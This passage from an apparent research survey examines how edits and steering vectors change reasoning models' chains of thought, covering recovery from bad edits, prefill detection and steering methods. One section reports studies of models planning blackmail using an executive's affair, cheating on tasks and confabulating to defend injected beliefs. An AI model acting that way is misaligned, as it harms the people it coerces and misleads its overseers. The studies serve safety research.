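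Short phrases can also make the reasoning more economical. Yang, Si and colleagues, in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, insert openings such as "Okay, moving on" or "Putting it together" at the start of a step. They do this where the model is unsure of its next token (high entropy). The software generates the model's natural next step alongside steps with imposed openings, and keeps the step S_i with the highest score:

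$$P(S_i) = \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{PPL}(S_i)^{-1}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(R(S_i)\big)$$

PPL is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. R measures how much the predictions change between early layers and the last one, which the researchers take as a sign of deeper reasoning. α sets the balance between the two, and Norm puts them on the same scale. Across six benchmarks, the method cut chains of thought to between 40.5 and 50.4% of their original length while keeping accuracy about the same or improving it. Inserting the phrases in a fixed pattern worked less well. It shortened the reasoning on easy problems but reduced accuracy on hard ones.

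Yang and colleagues wanted to reduce checking because, on MATH-500, wrong answers contained 12.5 times as many verification steps as right answers. That comparison can't show that checking causes errors, since harder problems make both more likely. Checking may also be how a model recovers from a bad edit.

### Recovering from bad edits

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how well nine open reasoning models recover. They used 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, along with smaller sets of science and logic questions. They took each model's own correct chain of thought and edited it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through. Then they deleted the rest and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the correct answer.

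Six of the seven kinds of edit affected only the current step. The seventh was a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. The table shows how much the chain of thought grew or shrank, not counting the inserted text. The medians and ranges are across nine models.

| Edit | Median change in length | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +6% | 0% to +404% |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | −37% | −62% to +331% |
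| Scatter random characters through the step | +18% | +6% to +502% |
| Replace the step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| Insert an invented mathematical fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
| Replace the step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +35% | +21% to +441% |

Most models recovered from almost all of the edits. In a related experiment that edited the chain of thought 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 on 94.0%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 65.3%. Early edits did more harm than late ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps were inserted, with some of the model's own reasoning between them.

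These rates may be lower on harder problems. Even the smallest model could solve every problem tested, so a larger model could often have ignored the damaged reasoning and started again. The strength of the model continuing the chain mattered more than which model had written it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's edited chains, while the smallest model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

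Some of the edits may also have been milder than intended. The paper's example is a problem in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The "wrong" step is that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, which is correct. If many of the wrong steps were like this one, the models had less to recover from.

Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After an inserted passage about slavery and the American Civil War, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its two-digit number. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

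Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed much of the doubt from the existing text, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than the other six edits, even though a manual check found that the paraphrases kept the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central recovery mechanism.

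They also tested doubt by adding the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic questions. This raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points after an early switch to unrelated reasoning. The gain was about one point at most after a wrong step or an invented fact, and no more than three points after a paraphrase. So expressing doubt helps a model leave an irrelevant topic. There is weaker evidence that doubt fixes errors in the mathematics, or that the loss of doubt explains all the harm from paraphrasing.

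The effect on length also varies more between models than the paper's summary suggests. Paraphrasing, which the paper says shortens reasoning, did so for seven of the nine models but more than tripled its length for the other two. One of those two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about four to seven times as much after every kind of edit, including the addition of a correct step. Restarting it at the same points with no edit would show whether the edits caused the extra length.

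### Whether an edit has to sound like the model

Most of these edits were off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written them itself. Macar and colleagues argue that off-policy edits can understate how much the text matters. In their blackmail scenario, and in a version about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model's reasoning in another context. To get on-policy sentences, they resampled at the insertion point and kept only sentences with the intended meaning.

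The off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers edited the five most influential positions or random ones.

A later comparison posted on a forum found nearly the opposite. Its researchers tried to steer models away from blackmail and from cheating on tasks, among other goals. They compared three methods:

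- inserting a prepared steering text at random positions
- replacing a telltale phrase with the steering text
- cutting the reasoning just before such a phrase and regenerating until the phrase no longer appeared, with up to ten attempts

Random insertion generally worked best. Replacing phrases was competitive only in the cheating setting. Regenerating the text, the on-policy method, didn't work in any setting, no matter how many regenerations the researchers allowed.

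| | Macar and colleagues | Forum comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open models for the blackmail scenario, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 for blackmail, other models for some other goals |
| Number of edits | Apparently one position at a time | Several per response, about a tenth of the chain apart |
| Inserted text | Often mild, such as "But I'm not sure." | Can be blunt, such as "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation" |
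| Resampling | Keeps sentences with a wanted meaning | Rejects text with an unwanted phrase |
| Measure | Change in the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing | Share of final outputs with the desired behaviour |

The resampling rules are more likely to be the main cause than the choice of model, since both studies included a version of DeepSeek-R1 in a blackmail scenario. Macar and colleagues resample to put a wanted thought into the reasoning, such as a doubt about the plan, whereas the forum researchers resample only to keep out certain words, which for blackmail included "leverage" and "pressure". A model that can't write "leverage" can still plan to use the affair against Kyle, and the forum researchers found that resampling produced the same behaviour in different words. Most of their removals succeeded within one or two attempts, so the failure usually wasn't caused by difficulty removing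 a phrase.

This explanation is an inference, because neither study tried both rules in the same experiment. It fits Macar and colleagues' earlier finding that removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed what the models did. It explains the conflict over resampling, but not why prepared text worked in only one of the studies. The number and bluntness of the insertions could explain that, since a single "But I'm not sure" is likely to affect a model less than a repeated, direct instruction. Testing both resampling rules and both kinds of prepared text at the same positions, with the same number of edits, would help settle the question.

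Macar and colleagues' data also complicate their conclusion. They classified how the reasoning changed within 128 characters of each insertion, roughly a sentence or two. In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan shifted almost as often after off-policy insertions (62.0 to 64.7%) as after on-policy ones (67.4%), yet the off-policy insertions hardly changed the final outcome. The two kinds differed more in how often they had no visible effect (11.4% of on-policy insertions, against 24.5 to 27.6% of off-policy ones) and in how often the model acknowledged them without changing its plan, which was about twice as common with on-policy insertions.

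One possible reason is that the model soon returned to its old plan. Another is that the shifts went in different directions and cancelled out. In one of the paper's examples, a handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" moved the model from a plan involving Kyle's passcode to one that exploited his affair. This shift brought the model closer to blackmail.

The on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. When the model speculated that Jessica might have Kyle's passcode, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" addressed that idea directly, while "But I'm not sure" could refer to almost anything. Macar and colleagues also had an agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. So making a sentence likely isn't enough, but we can't tell from this result whether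 the difference came from the model's own style or from a closer connection to what it had just written.

The selection of positions could matter too. Where the model never wrote a suitable doubt, there was no on-policy sentence to test, so the on-policy results may overrepresent positions where the model was already more likely to reconsider.

In mathematics, by contrast, handwritten insertions immediately shifted the plan more often than resampled ones (64.7% of cases versus 55.1%), although the resampled ones had a slightly higher average score for the size of the local effect. In *Thinking Intervention*, one handwritten sentence raised refusals by about 40 points, which is also evidence against a general rule that prepared text has little effect. However, that sentence came before the model had formed any plan, and a reasoning model might plausibly have written something like it.

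### Noticing the edit and resisting it

A model might resist an edit because it recognises that someone else wrote the text, or because it disagrees with the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and resistance separately, using prefills, which are text that someone else has put into the model's own turn. The model detects a prefill if it says, when asked, that the text isn't its own, and resists it if it moves away from the position in the text.

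A model may reject harmful text without suspecting an edit, so the researchers used preferences between harmless options, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model chose the same option in all seven wordings, then gave it reasoning that favoured the other option and stopped mid-sentence. After the model had finished the reasoning and answered, the researchers asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

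For edited reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted 48.6% of the edits. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of edited texts the model catches and the share of unedited texts it correctly accepts. Opus 4.5 never disowned unedited text, so

$$0.676 = \frac{\text{share caught} + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{share caught} \approx 0.35$$

The model therefore missed about two-thirds of the edits under the standard question, which allowed no reasoning before the answer because it was meant to give a cautious estimate. Under the strongest elicitation, the model caught 95%. Letting a model reason, describing the kind of edit in detail, or warning it beforehand could all raise detection, but warnings also caused more false alarms.

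Across all the models, kinds of edit and directions of preference, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. This compares averages, so it shows that a model with high detection doesn't necessarily have high resistance, but not that the two are unrelated in individual responses. When its reasoning was edited, Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the edit in 25% of responses and detected it without resisting in 11%. Combined with the overall rates, these figures imply that it resisted about 69% of the edits it detected and 39% of those it missed. But detection may not have caused the resistance. The question about edits came after the answer, so a model that had just reversed its position could have taken the reversal as a clue that its reasoning had been edited.

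Detection and resistance depended on different features of the inserted text. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without detecting the edit to its reasoning.

In more realistic transcripts, models may use clues that have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues found that the evaluation software had inserted hidden formatting tags into messages written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when explaining its judgements, and removing them changed the results. On programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the transcripts, including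 most of its own successful ones. In a test with misaligned behaviour in the earlier turns, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the transcripts, but the false-alarm rate could not be estimated because there were no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written.

Developers of closed models don't let outsiders write into the hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues opened a block labelled as thinking in the visible response. The 67.6% for Opus 4.5 comes from such a block, and the model may treat text there differently from its real reasoning.

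Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, avoided this problem by using four open models whose actual reasoning they could edit. They edited half of the chains and told the models that edits were possible. The models' accuracy at detecting edits was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

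The four models were also about as good at finding edits in other models' reasoning as in their own, so they were probably looking for oddities rather than recognising their own style. When Napa and colleagues told them that a step had been paraphrased or deleted, the models found the right place less than 10% of the time. They located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases. In a related test, their accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow logically.

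These results don't contradict those for Opus 4.5, since the models, edits and questions all differed. Both studies suggest that models seldom mention edits unprompted. When Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue edited conversations, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the replaced text, and they did so rarely.

A model can also explain an alteration away. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a model edited to hold a false belief about what the user had asked for. When the model noticed the discrepancy, it wrote that the user had changed their mind, rather than concluding that someone had altered it. A warning made it discuss the conflict in its reasoning, but it still acted on the false belief. Visible hesitation after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the edit failed.

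### When an edit changes nothing

Some faithfulness tests treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning didn't matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the dots test in which the researchers replace the whole chain of thought with "..." and compare the new answer ŷ_corr with the original ŷ:

$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{corr}} \neq \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

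A chain counts as faithful if F = 1 and unfaithful if F = 0. But an unchanged answer shows only that the model could reach that answer without the written steps. A model that can solve an easy problem in two ways may still have used those steps when they were there.

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret when the model can continue after the edit. Suppose a researcher changes the cost of the tickets from 12 to 14 euros and the model still answers 8. If it wrote "Wait, 4 × 3 is 12", it corrected the false number, so the edit affected the reasoning but not the answer. If it wrote 20 − 12 = 8 without mentioning the error, it may have recalculated the cost from the question. If it wrote 20 − 14 = 6 and then answered 8, the answer did not come from the written subtraction. A test that records only final answers would score all three cases the same.

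If the model answers 6, the false number caused the new answer, so the model can use a number written at that point in the text. This makes it more likely that the model also used the original 12, but doesn't prove it. The model might normally work out the answer directly from the question and use the written cost only when it conflicts with the question.

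## Steering vectors that change how a model reasons

A steering vector changes a model's activations without changing the existing text, so it adds no odd sentence that the model could detect and reject. Researchers mostly use steering vectors to make a model check its work more or less often, but can also use them to test whether the written reasoning matters.

### The difference between two averages

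The usual way to get a steering vector is the difference-of-means method. Researchers save activations from one layer at places where the model shows a behaviour (the set D₊) and at places for comparison (D₋), average each set, and subtract:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{q \in D_-} a(q)$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Its average is (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 1) elsewhere, so the steering vector, which is the difference between these averages, is (2, 0). Its second number is 0 because that number is the same in both averages. Adding half of the vector to the activation (1, 2) gives (2, 2). The added part has length 1 and the original activation has length √5 ≈ 2.24, so the change is about 45% of the original length.

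Any other difference between the two groups also ends up in the vector. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflection Steering* that reflective and non-reflective passages differ in content, position in the text and the length of the reasoning around them. For example, if a model backtracks mostly late in long answers, its backtracking vector will partly encode being late in a long answer.

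### Steering backtracking and uncertainty

Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial reasoning and lateral thinking. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen-1.5B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B) solved them, and GPT-4o split their reasoning into passages and labelled each by behaviour. The researchers made vectors for four behaviours: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge.

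For each labelled stretch, they averaged the activations over the stretch and the token just before it, up to ten tokens. They included the earlier token because the activations that lead to backtracking may occur before the model writes "Wait". For comparison, they averaged over the whole dataset, including the labelled stretches. In the two-number example, if a tenth of the data were backtracking, the overall average would be (1.2, 1) and the vector would be (1.8, 0), which is shorter but has the same direction. The length makes no difference because they then rescaled every vector to a standard length.

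To choose a layer, they used attribution patching, which is a fast approximation of activation patching. Activation patching replaces an activation a with another one, a′, and measures how much some output measure L changes. This takes a separate run for every place tested. Attribution patching estimates the change from the slope of L:

$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

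One backward pass gives the slopes at every layer. For steering, a′ − a is the vector u. If the slope at some layer is (0.3, −0.1) and the vector is (2, 0), the estimated effect is 0.3 × 2 + (−0.1) × 0 = 0.6. The scores peaked in the middle layers, and the researchers steered backtracking at layer 12 in Llama-8B, 17 in Qwen-1.5B and 29 in Qwen-14B. They ignored high scores in early layers where the vectors closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens.

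These scores are a rough guide at best. A slope predicts the effect of small changes well, but these vectors are as long as a typical activation. The paper also gives the measure as KL divergence, but the divergence between edited and unedited predictions is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Its slope there is zero, so a strictly linear estimate would be zero at every layer. The published scores must therefore come from some variant of that measure.

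The steering results are better evidence. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector raised the share of tokens labelled with its behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. Venhoff and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers became more or less accurate. They acknowledge that GPT-4o, which provided the labels both for making the vectors and for testing them, sometimes mislabelled passages. A vector that only made the text sound like backtracking might therefore have scored well.

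The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty also had a moderate positive cosine similarity, so adding one moves the activation partly in the direction of the other. The paper treats the two as different mechanisms. Confirming this would require measuring how much each vector changes the behaviour associated with the other.

### What a "backtracking direction" represents

A vector can cause backtracking without representing it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the distilled Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the distilled model's chains of thought through both models and derived a vector from each one's activations at layer 10. The best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

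The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model produced the backtracking words "wait" and "hmm" about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a representation the base model already had, and they suggest that the direction stands for some more abstract concept.

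They also ruled out the simplest explanation, that the vector directly raises the probability of writing "wait". When they multiplied the base model's vector by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, the result didn't favour "wait" or "but". Yet the direction was a poor detector of backtracking. It was present in activations throughout the text, including many places where the model carried on normally, and absent at some places where it did backtrack. The name "backtracking direction" describes how one model reacts when someone adds the vector, not what the vector represents or whether the model normally relies on it to decide when to backtrack.

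Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though much less than the vector did. Some of the vector's effect may therefore be a general reaction to disturbance, like the doubt that von Recum and colleagues' models expressed after bad text edits. Counting the keyword also became a less reliable measure of backtracking under steering. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength. When the researchers read sentences themselves, they classified about 83% as backtracking.

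More than one direction can control the same behaviour. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the moments when a model has proposed an answer and could stop. The three 32-billion-parameter models they studied proposed an answer six to ten times per response on average, but in 84–89% of responses they proposed the same answer each time.

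They made two vectors from these moments. For the confidence vector, they added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. For the commitment vector, they subtracted the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at the last one. The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting each vector, first in the probability that the next word is one like "Wait" or "But", then in the stated confidence.

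| Model | Backtracking: confidence vector | Backtracking: commitment vector | Stated confidence: confidence vector | Stated confidence: commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.29 | 1.22 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.09 | 0.56 |

The confidence and commitment vectors control backtracking about equally well, but only the confidence vector has a large effect on stated confidence. The two are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers that worked best. The logit lens suggests that they work differently. Olmo's confidence vector corresponds to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", while its commitment vector favours the marker that ends the reasoning over words such as "However".

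The size of a vector's steering effect is also a poor guide to how closely the model follows that vector without steering. In unsteered Olmo and Qwen, activations tended to point further along the confidence vector at final proposals (correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled model the correlation was zero, even though steering with the confidence vector had its largest effect there. The vector did track the probability of a backtracking word in all three models, so it has some relation to their natural behavior. Cheng and colleagues caution that steering doesn't show that the models use the direction as strongly as steering applies it.

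They also compared steering with a text edit that appended a confident sentence after a proposal. The edit made the model stop reasoning within 128 tokens more often than steering did, but appending a neutral sentence had much of the same effect. Beyond the increase from the neutral sentence, the confident wording added 9.7%, 9.1% and 20.4% in the three models, compared with 10.5%, 15.6% and 26.2% for steering. So the text edit's apparent advantage came from adding a sentence rather than from its confident wording.

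### Finding places to steer with keywords

Some researchers steer to improve accuracy. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the reasoning at blank lines and sorts the paragraphs by keyword. A paragraph that starts with "Alternatively" or contains "another approach" is a transition. One that starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify" or "make sure" is a reflection. The remaining paragraphs are execution. The steering vector is the mean activation for execution minus the mean for the other two groups, and *SEAL* adds it at each paragraph break.

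On MATH-500, SEAL raised the accuracy of the R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 67.0% to 78.0% and shortened its average response from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens. A simpler method, which lowers the probability of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", reached 76.6%. It left more reflection in place than SEAL did, because the model often expressed the same doubt in other words. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from execution lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 65.0%, so the effect depends on the direction of steering.

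SEAL treats every keyword match as a sign of the behaviour. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 541 reflections and transitions from the model's answers to 100 problems, cut the text at each one, and sampled ten continuations of up to 128 tokens. The stability score is the share of continuations in which a reflection or transition appeared again.

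The average score was 0.167. At 292 points the behaviour never returned, and only 36 reached the threshold of 0.8, so the paper classifies 93.3% as unstable. This threshold is strict, since a behaviour that came back in seven of ten continuations still counts as unstable. Ten samples also can't distinguish a rare behaviour from one that never recurs. If the true probability is 0.1, the behaviour will be absent from all ten continuations about 35% of the time.

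### The dilution argument

Zhuang and colleagues argue that unstable points weaken the vector. They write the activation at a detected point b as

$$h_b = z_b\,\delta + \mu(c_b) + \varepsilon_b$$

where δ is the direction for the behaviour, μ(c_b) depends on the context, and ε_b is noise. The term z_b is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and it equals 1 with probability p_b. The argument makes three assumptions:

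- The context terms have about the same average at detected points and in execution paragraphs, so they cancel.
- The noise is independent from point to point and averages zero.
- Execution paragraphs contain none of the behaviour.

Subtracting the average execution activation then leaves, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[d] \approx \bar{p}\,\delta$$

where p̄ is the mean of the probabilities p_b. With p̄ = 0.167, the vector keeps only a sixth of the possible signal. Rescaling it doesn't help, because that enlarges the noise by the same factor.

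z_b can't be random if the activation comes from before the keyword, because the same text always gives the same activation. More accurately, the activation contains a weak tendency to reflect at some points and a strong one at others. The average is still p̄δ, but under this description many unstable points contain a weak signal and are not false detections. Their instability also fits Bogdan and colleagues' finding that resampling often replaces expressions of doubt with something else.

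The proposed remedy, stability filtering, keeps only points that score at least 0.8. Their average score is about 0.9, and the paper estimates that this makes the signal 0.9/0.167 ≈ 5.4 times stronger. But if the noise is independent across points, averaging 36 points instead of 541 makes the result √(541/36) ≈ 3.9 times noisier, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of about 1.4.

With responses limited to 1,024 tokens, the filtered vector scored 49.6% on MATH-500, compared with 42.6% for SEAL. Weighting each point by its score instead of filtering gained only 2.2 percentage points over SEAL. Vectors made from the same number of randomly selected points scored 42.5% on average, so using fewer points did not in itself improve accuracy.

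If noise were the main problem with SEAL's vector, a vector made from a random fifteenth of the points should have done clearly worse, but it did just as well. The first assumption is more likely to be the problem. Zhuang and colleagues call it strong, because models tend to reflect at harder or more uncertain moments, so the context terms may not cancel. More data would not remove such a consistent difference, but a stronger signal would outweigh it. Stable points may also be a different kind of moment, such as just after the model has found an answer.

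The researchers tried to remove part of this difference directly. They ran the questions alone through the model, found the four main directions in which the activations varied, and removed those directions from the vector. This gained 1.6 points over SEAL without filtering and 0.8 points when added to it.

Steering strength may explain some of the remaining advantage. SEAL's accuracy at 1,024 tokens rose from 25.8% to 34.8% to 42.6% as the strength increased from 20 to 50 to 100, the highest value in the comparison. A better-aligned vector of the same length pushes further along δ, so a stronger SEAL vector might have closed some of the gap.

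### Accuracy and the token limit

The main comparison allowed up to 4,096 tokens per response and used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The word counts are averages per response.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Words | Reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| Vector derived from that prompt | 61.0% | 1,604 | 39.4 |
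| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Stability filtering plus removal of question content | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

The filtered vector also worked without changes on two other models with the same architecture, where it scored five and six points higher than SEAL.

The prompt that Zhuang and colleagues tested did fairly well, although they say that reflection is hard to control through prompts. It gained 6.4 points, about half of SEAL's gain, and removed more than a third of the reflection keywords. They tried only a few wordings, but they tuned the vector's strength and threshold, choosing the threshold using the same 500 problems. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

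The token limit may account for part of the improvement. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer counts as wrong, so any method that shortens responses can raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. Chen and colleagues' results on the same model and problems help to show how much the limit matters. Their limit must have been higher, since their unsteered responses averaged 4,526 tokens.

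| Setting | Unsteered | SEAL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, 1,024 tokens | 18.2% | 42.6% | 24.4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 4,096 tokens, greedy | 60.8% | 73.4% | 12.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, higher limit, greedy | 67.0% | 78.0% | 11.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, sampling | 79.9% | 81.6% | 1.7 |

Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 halves SEAL's gain, as expected if the limit were responsible for it. Raising the limit further makes little difference, but switching from greedy decoding to sampling removes most of the remaining gain. Sampling alone raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 12.9 points, more than SEAL added under greedy decoding. The likely reason is that greedy decoding can trap a small model in a loop of repeated checks that would continue past any reasonable token limit. Both steering and sampling get the model out of such loops.

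Length can't explain everything, however, because the prompt shortened responses almost as much as SEAL on average but scored six points lower. Chen and colleagues also found larger gains with sampling on programming problems, such as 6.6 points for both the 7-billion-parameter model and QwQ-32B. Token limits may affect those results too. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports that controlling when reasoning ends can substantially increase the number of problems solved within a fixed token limit, for models that tend to exceed it. Running the stability-filtered vector with sampling and a much higher limit would show how much of its 17.6-point gain comes from better reasoning.

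### Results with room to finish

Later studies with sampling and a limit of 32,768 tokens found that less reflection mainly saves tokens. Hu and colleagues first remove from their reflection vector the part that points along the average reasoning activation. Then, instead of adding a fixed vector, they shrink the part of each activation h that lies along the remaining direction d, which has length 1:

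$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)\,d\,d^\top h$$

With d = (1, 0) and α = 0.7, the activation (1, 2) becomes (0.7, 2). The method leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along d, and makes a large change only if that component is large. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method reduced reasoning tokens on MATH-500 by 21.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. On the 350 problems that the researchers hadn't used to build the vector, it reduced reasoning tokens by 23.4%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

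Cheng and colleagues added a tenth of their confidence vector throughout the response. This shortened responses by 8.4 to 20.0% across their three models and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy tended to fall more on harder problems. Olmo's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. Leaving the first 5,000 tokens unsteered recovered much of the lost accuracy but undid about half or more of the reduction in length. The researchers suggest that confidence does the most harm early, when the model may still need to change its approach.

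A vector can also come from edited descriptions of activations. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a verbalizer and reconstructor like those described earlier for Qwen3-1.7B. Vitenko then edited the descriptions at 35 points in one chain of thought where the model was about to express doubt, so that they predicted the solution would continue. The vector is the average difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. Adding it at paragraph breaks reduced token use by 45.8% on the easy GSM8K problems and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, it reduced token use by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested. Strong steering also made the smallest model switch to Chinese in 37% of its responses to hard problems.

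The losses on hard problems are unsurprising, because the vector steers the model away from useful checks as well as useless ones. At one of the 35 points, the model was about to notice that it had calculated an area of 624 when the problem gave 288, and removing that doubt would have left the error in place. Vitenko found that a probe could predict, with an AUROC of 0.84, which paragraph breaks came before a check that corrected a wrong answer. But neither of his two attempts to steer more selectively improved the trade-off between length and accuracy.

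### Better answers without better reasoning

Some vectors improve accuracy by changing very little of the text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and full training, mostly by making the first word of the response "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, recovered about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier improved accuracy further and also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", so its effect went beyond the opening word.

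A vector that pointed towards correct reasoning would be more useful than one that reduces checking, but researchers have had trouble finding one. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a vector in a 3-million-parameter model that they trained on an arithmetic game. The model combines six numbers to reach a target and can undo a move when it gets stuck, so the researchers could compute exactly, at every step, whether the target was still reachable.

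Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The researchers then tried steering with the probes' directions, with differences of means, and with vectors optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. None of these consistently improved the reasoning, even though the probes predicted correctness reliably and the researchers had exact labels and access to every layer and attention head. The model was small and trained on a single game, so it may not be representative of large reasoning models.

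## How few tokens, heads and steps need to be changed

SEAL and its successors steer at every paragraph break, and Cheng and colleagues shortened responses by steering every token. Other methods change the model at a single token or in a few attention heads, and some have large effects. A method that acts in few places may still be invasive, because the change at those places may be very large and everything the model writes afterwards may depend on it.

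### One feature at the first token

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change at the first generated token can make a model reason when the prompt asks for only the answer. They ran 1,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K training set through each model twice, once with a prompt asking for a direct answer and once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Using a sparse autoencoder on one middle-to-late layer, they found the features whose activity at the first token differed most between the two prompts, then kept those that helped when steered.

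To steer, they raise the input a_k of feature k by α times its average size. They decode the features with and without the increase, and add only the difference to the activation h:

$$\tilde a_k = a_k + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}|a_k|, \qquad \tilde h = h + \big(\hat h_{\text{steered}} - \hat h\big)$$

Adding the difference keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the model. One feature was steered in each of two Llama models, five in each of two Qwen3 models and ten in each of two Gemma 3 models, with α between 15 and 70.

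In Llama-3.1-8B, steering one feature once raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for the step-by-step prompt. Steered responses averaged 83 tokens, and responses to the step-by-step prompt averaged 234. Steering with a difference-of-means vector did nearly as well on this model (68.4%) but had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B.

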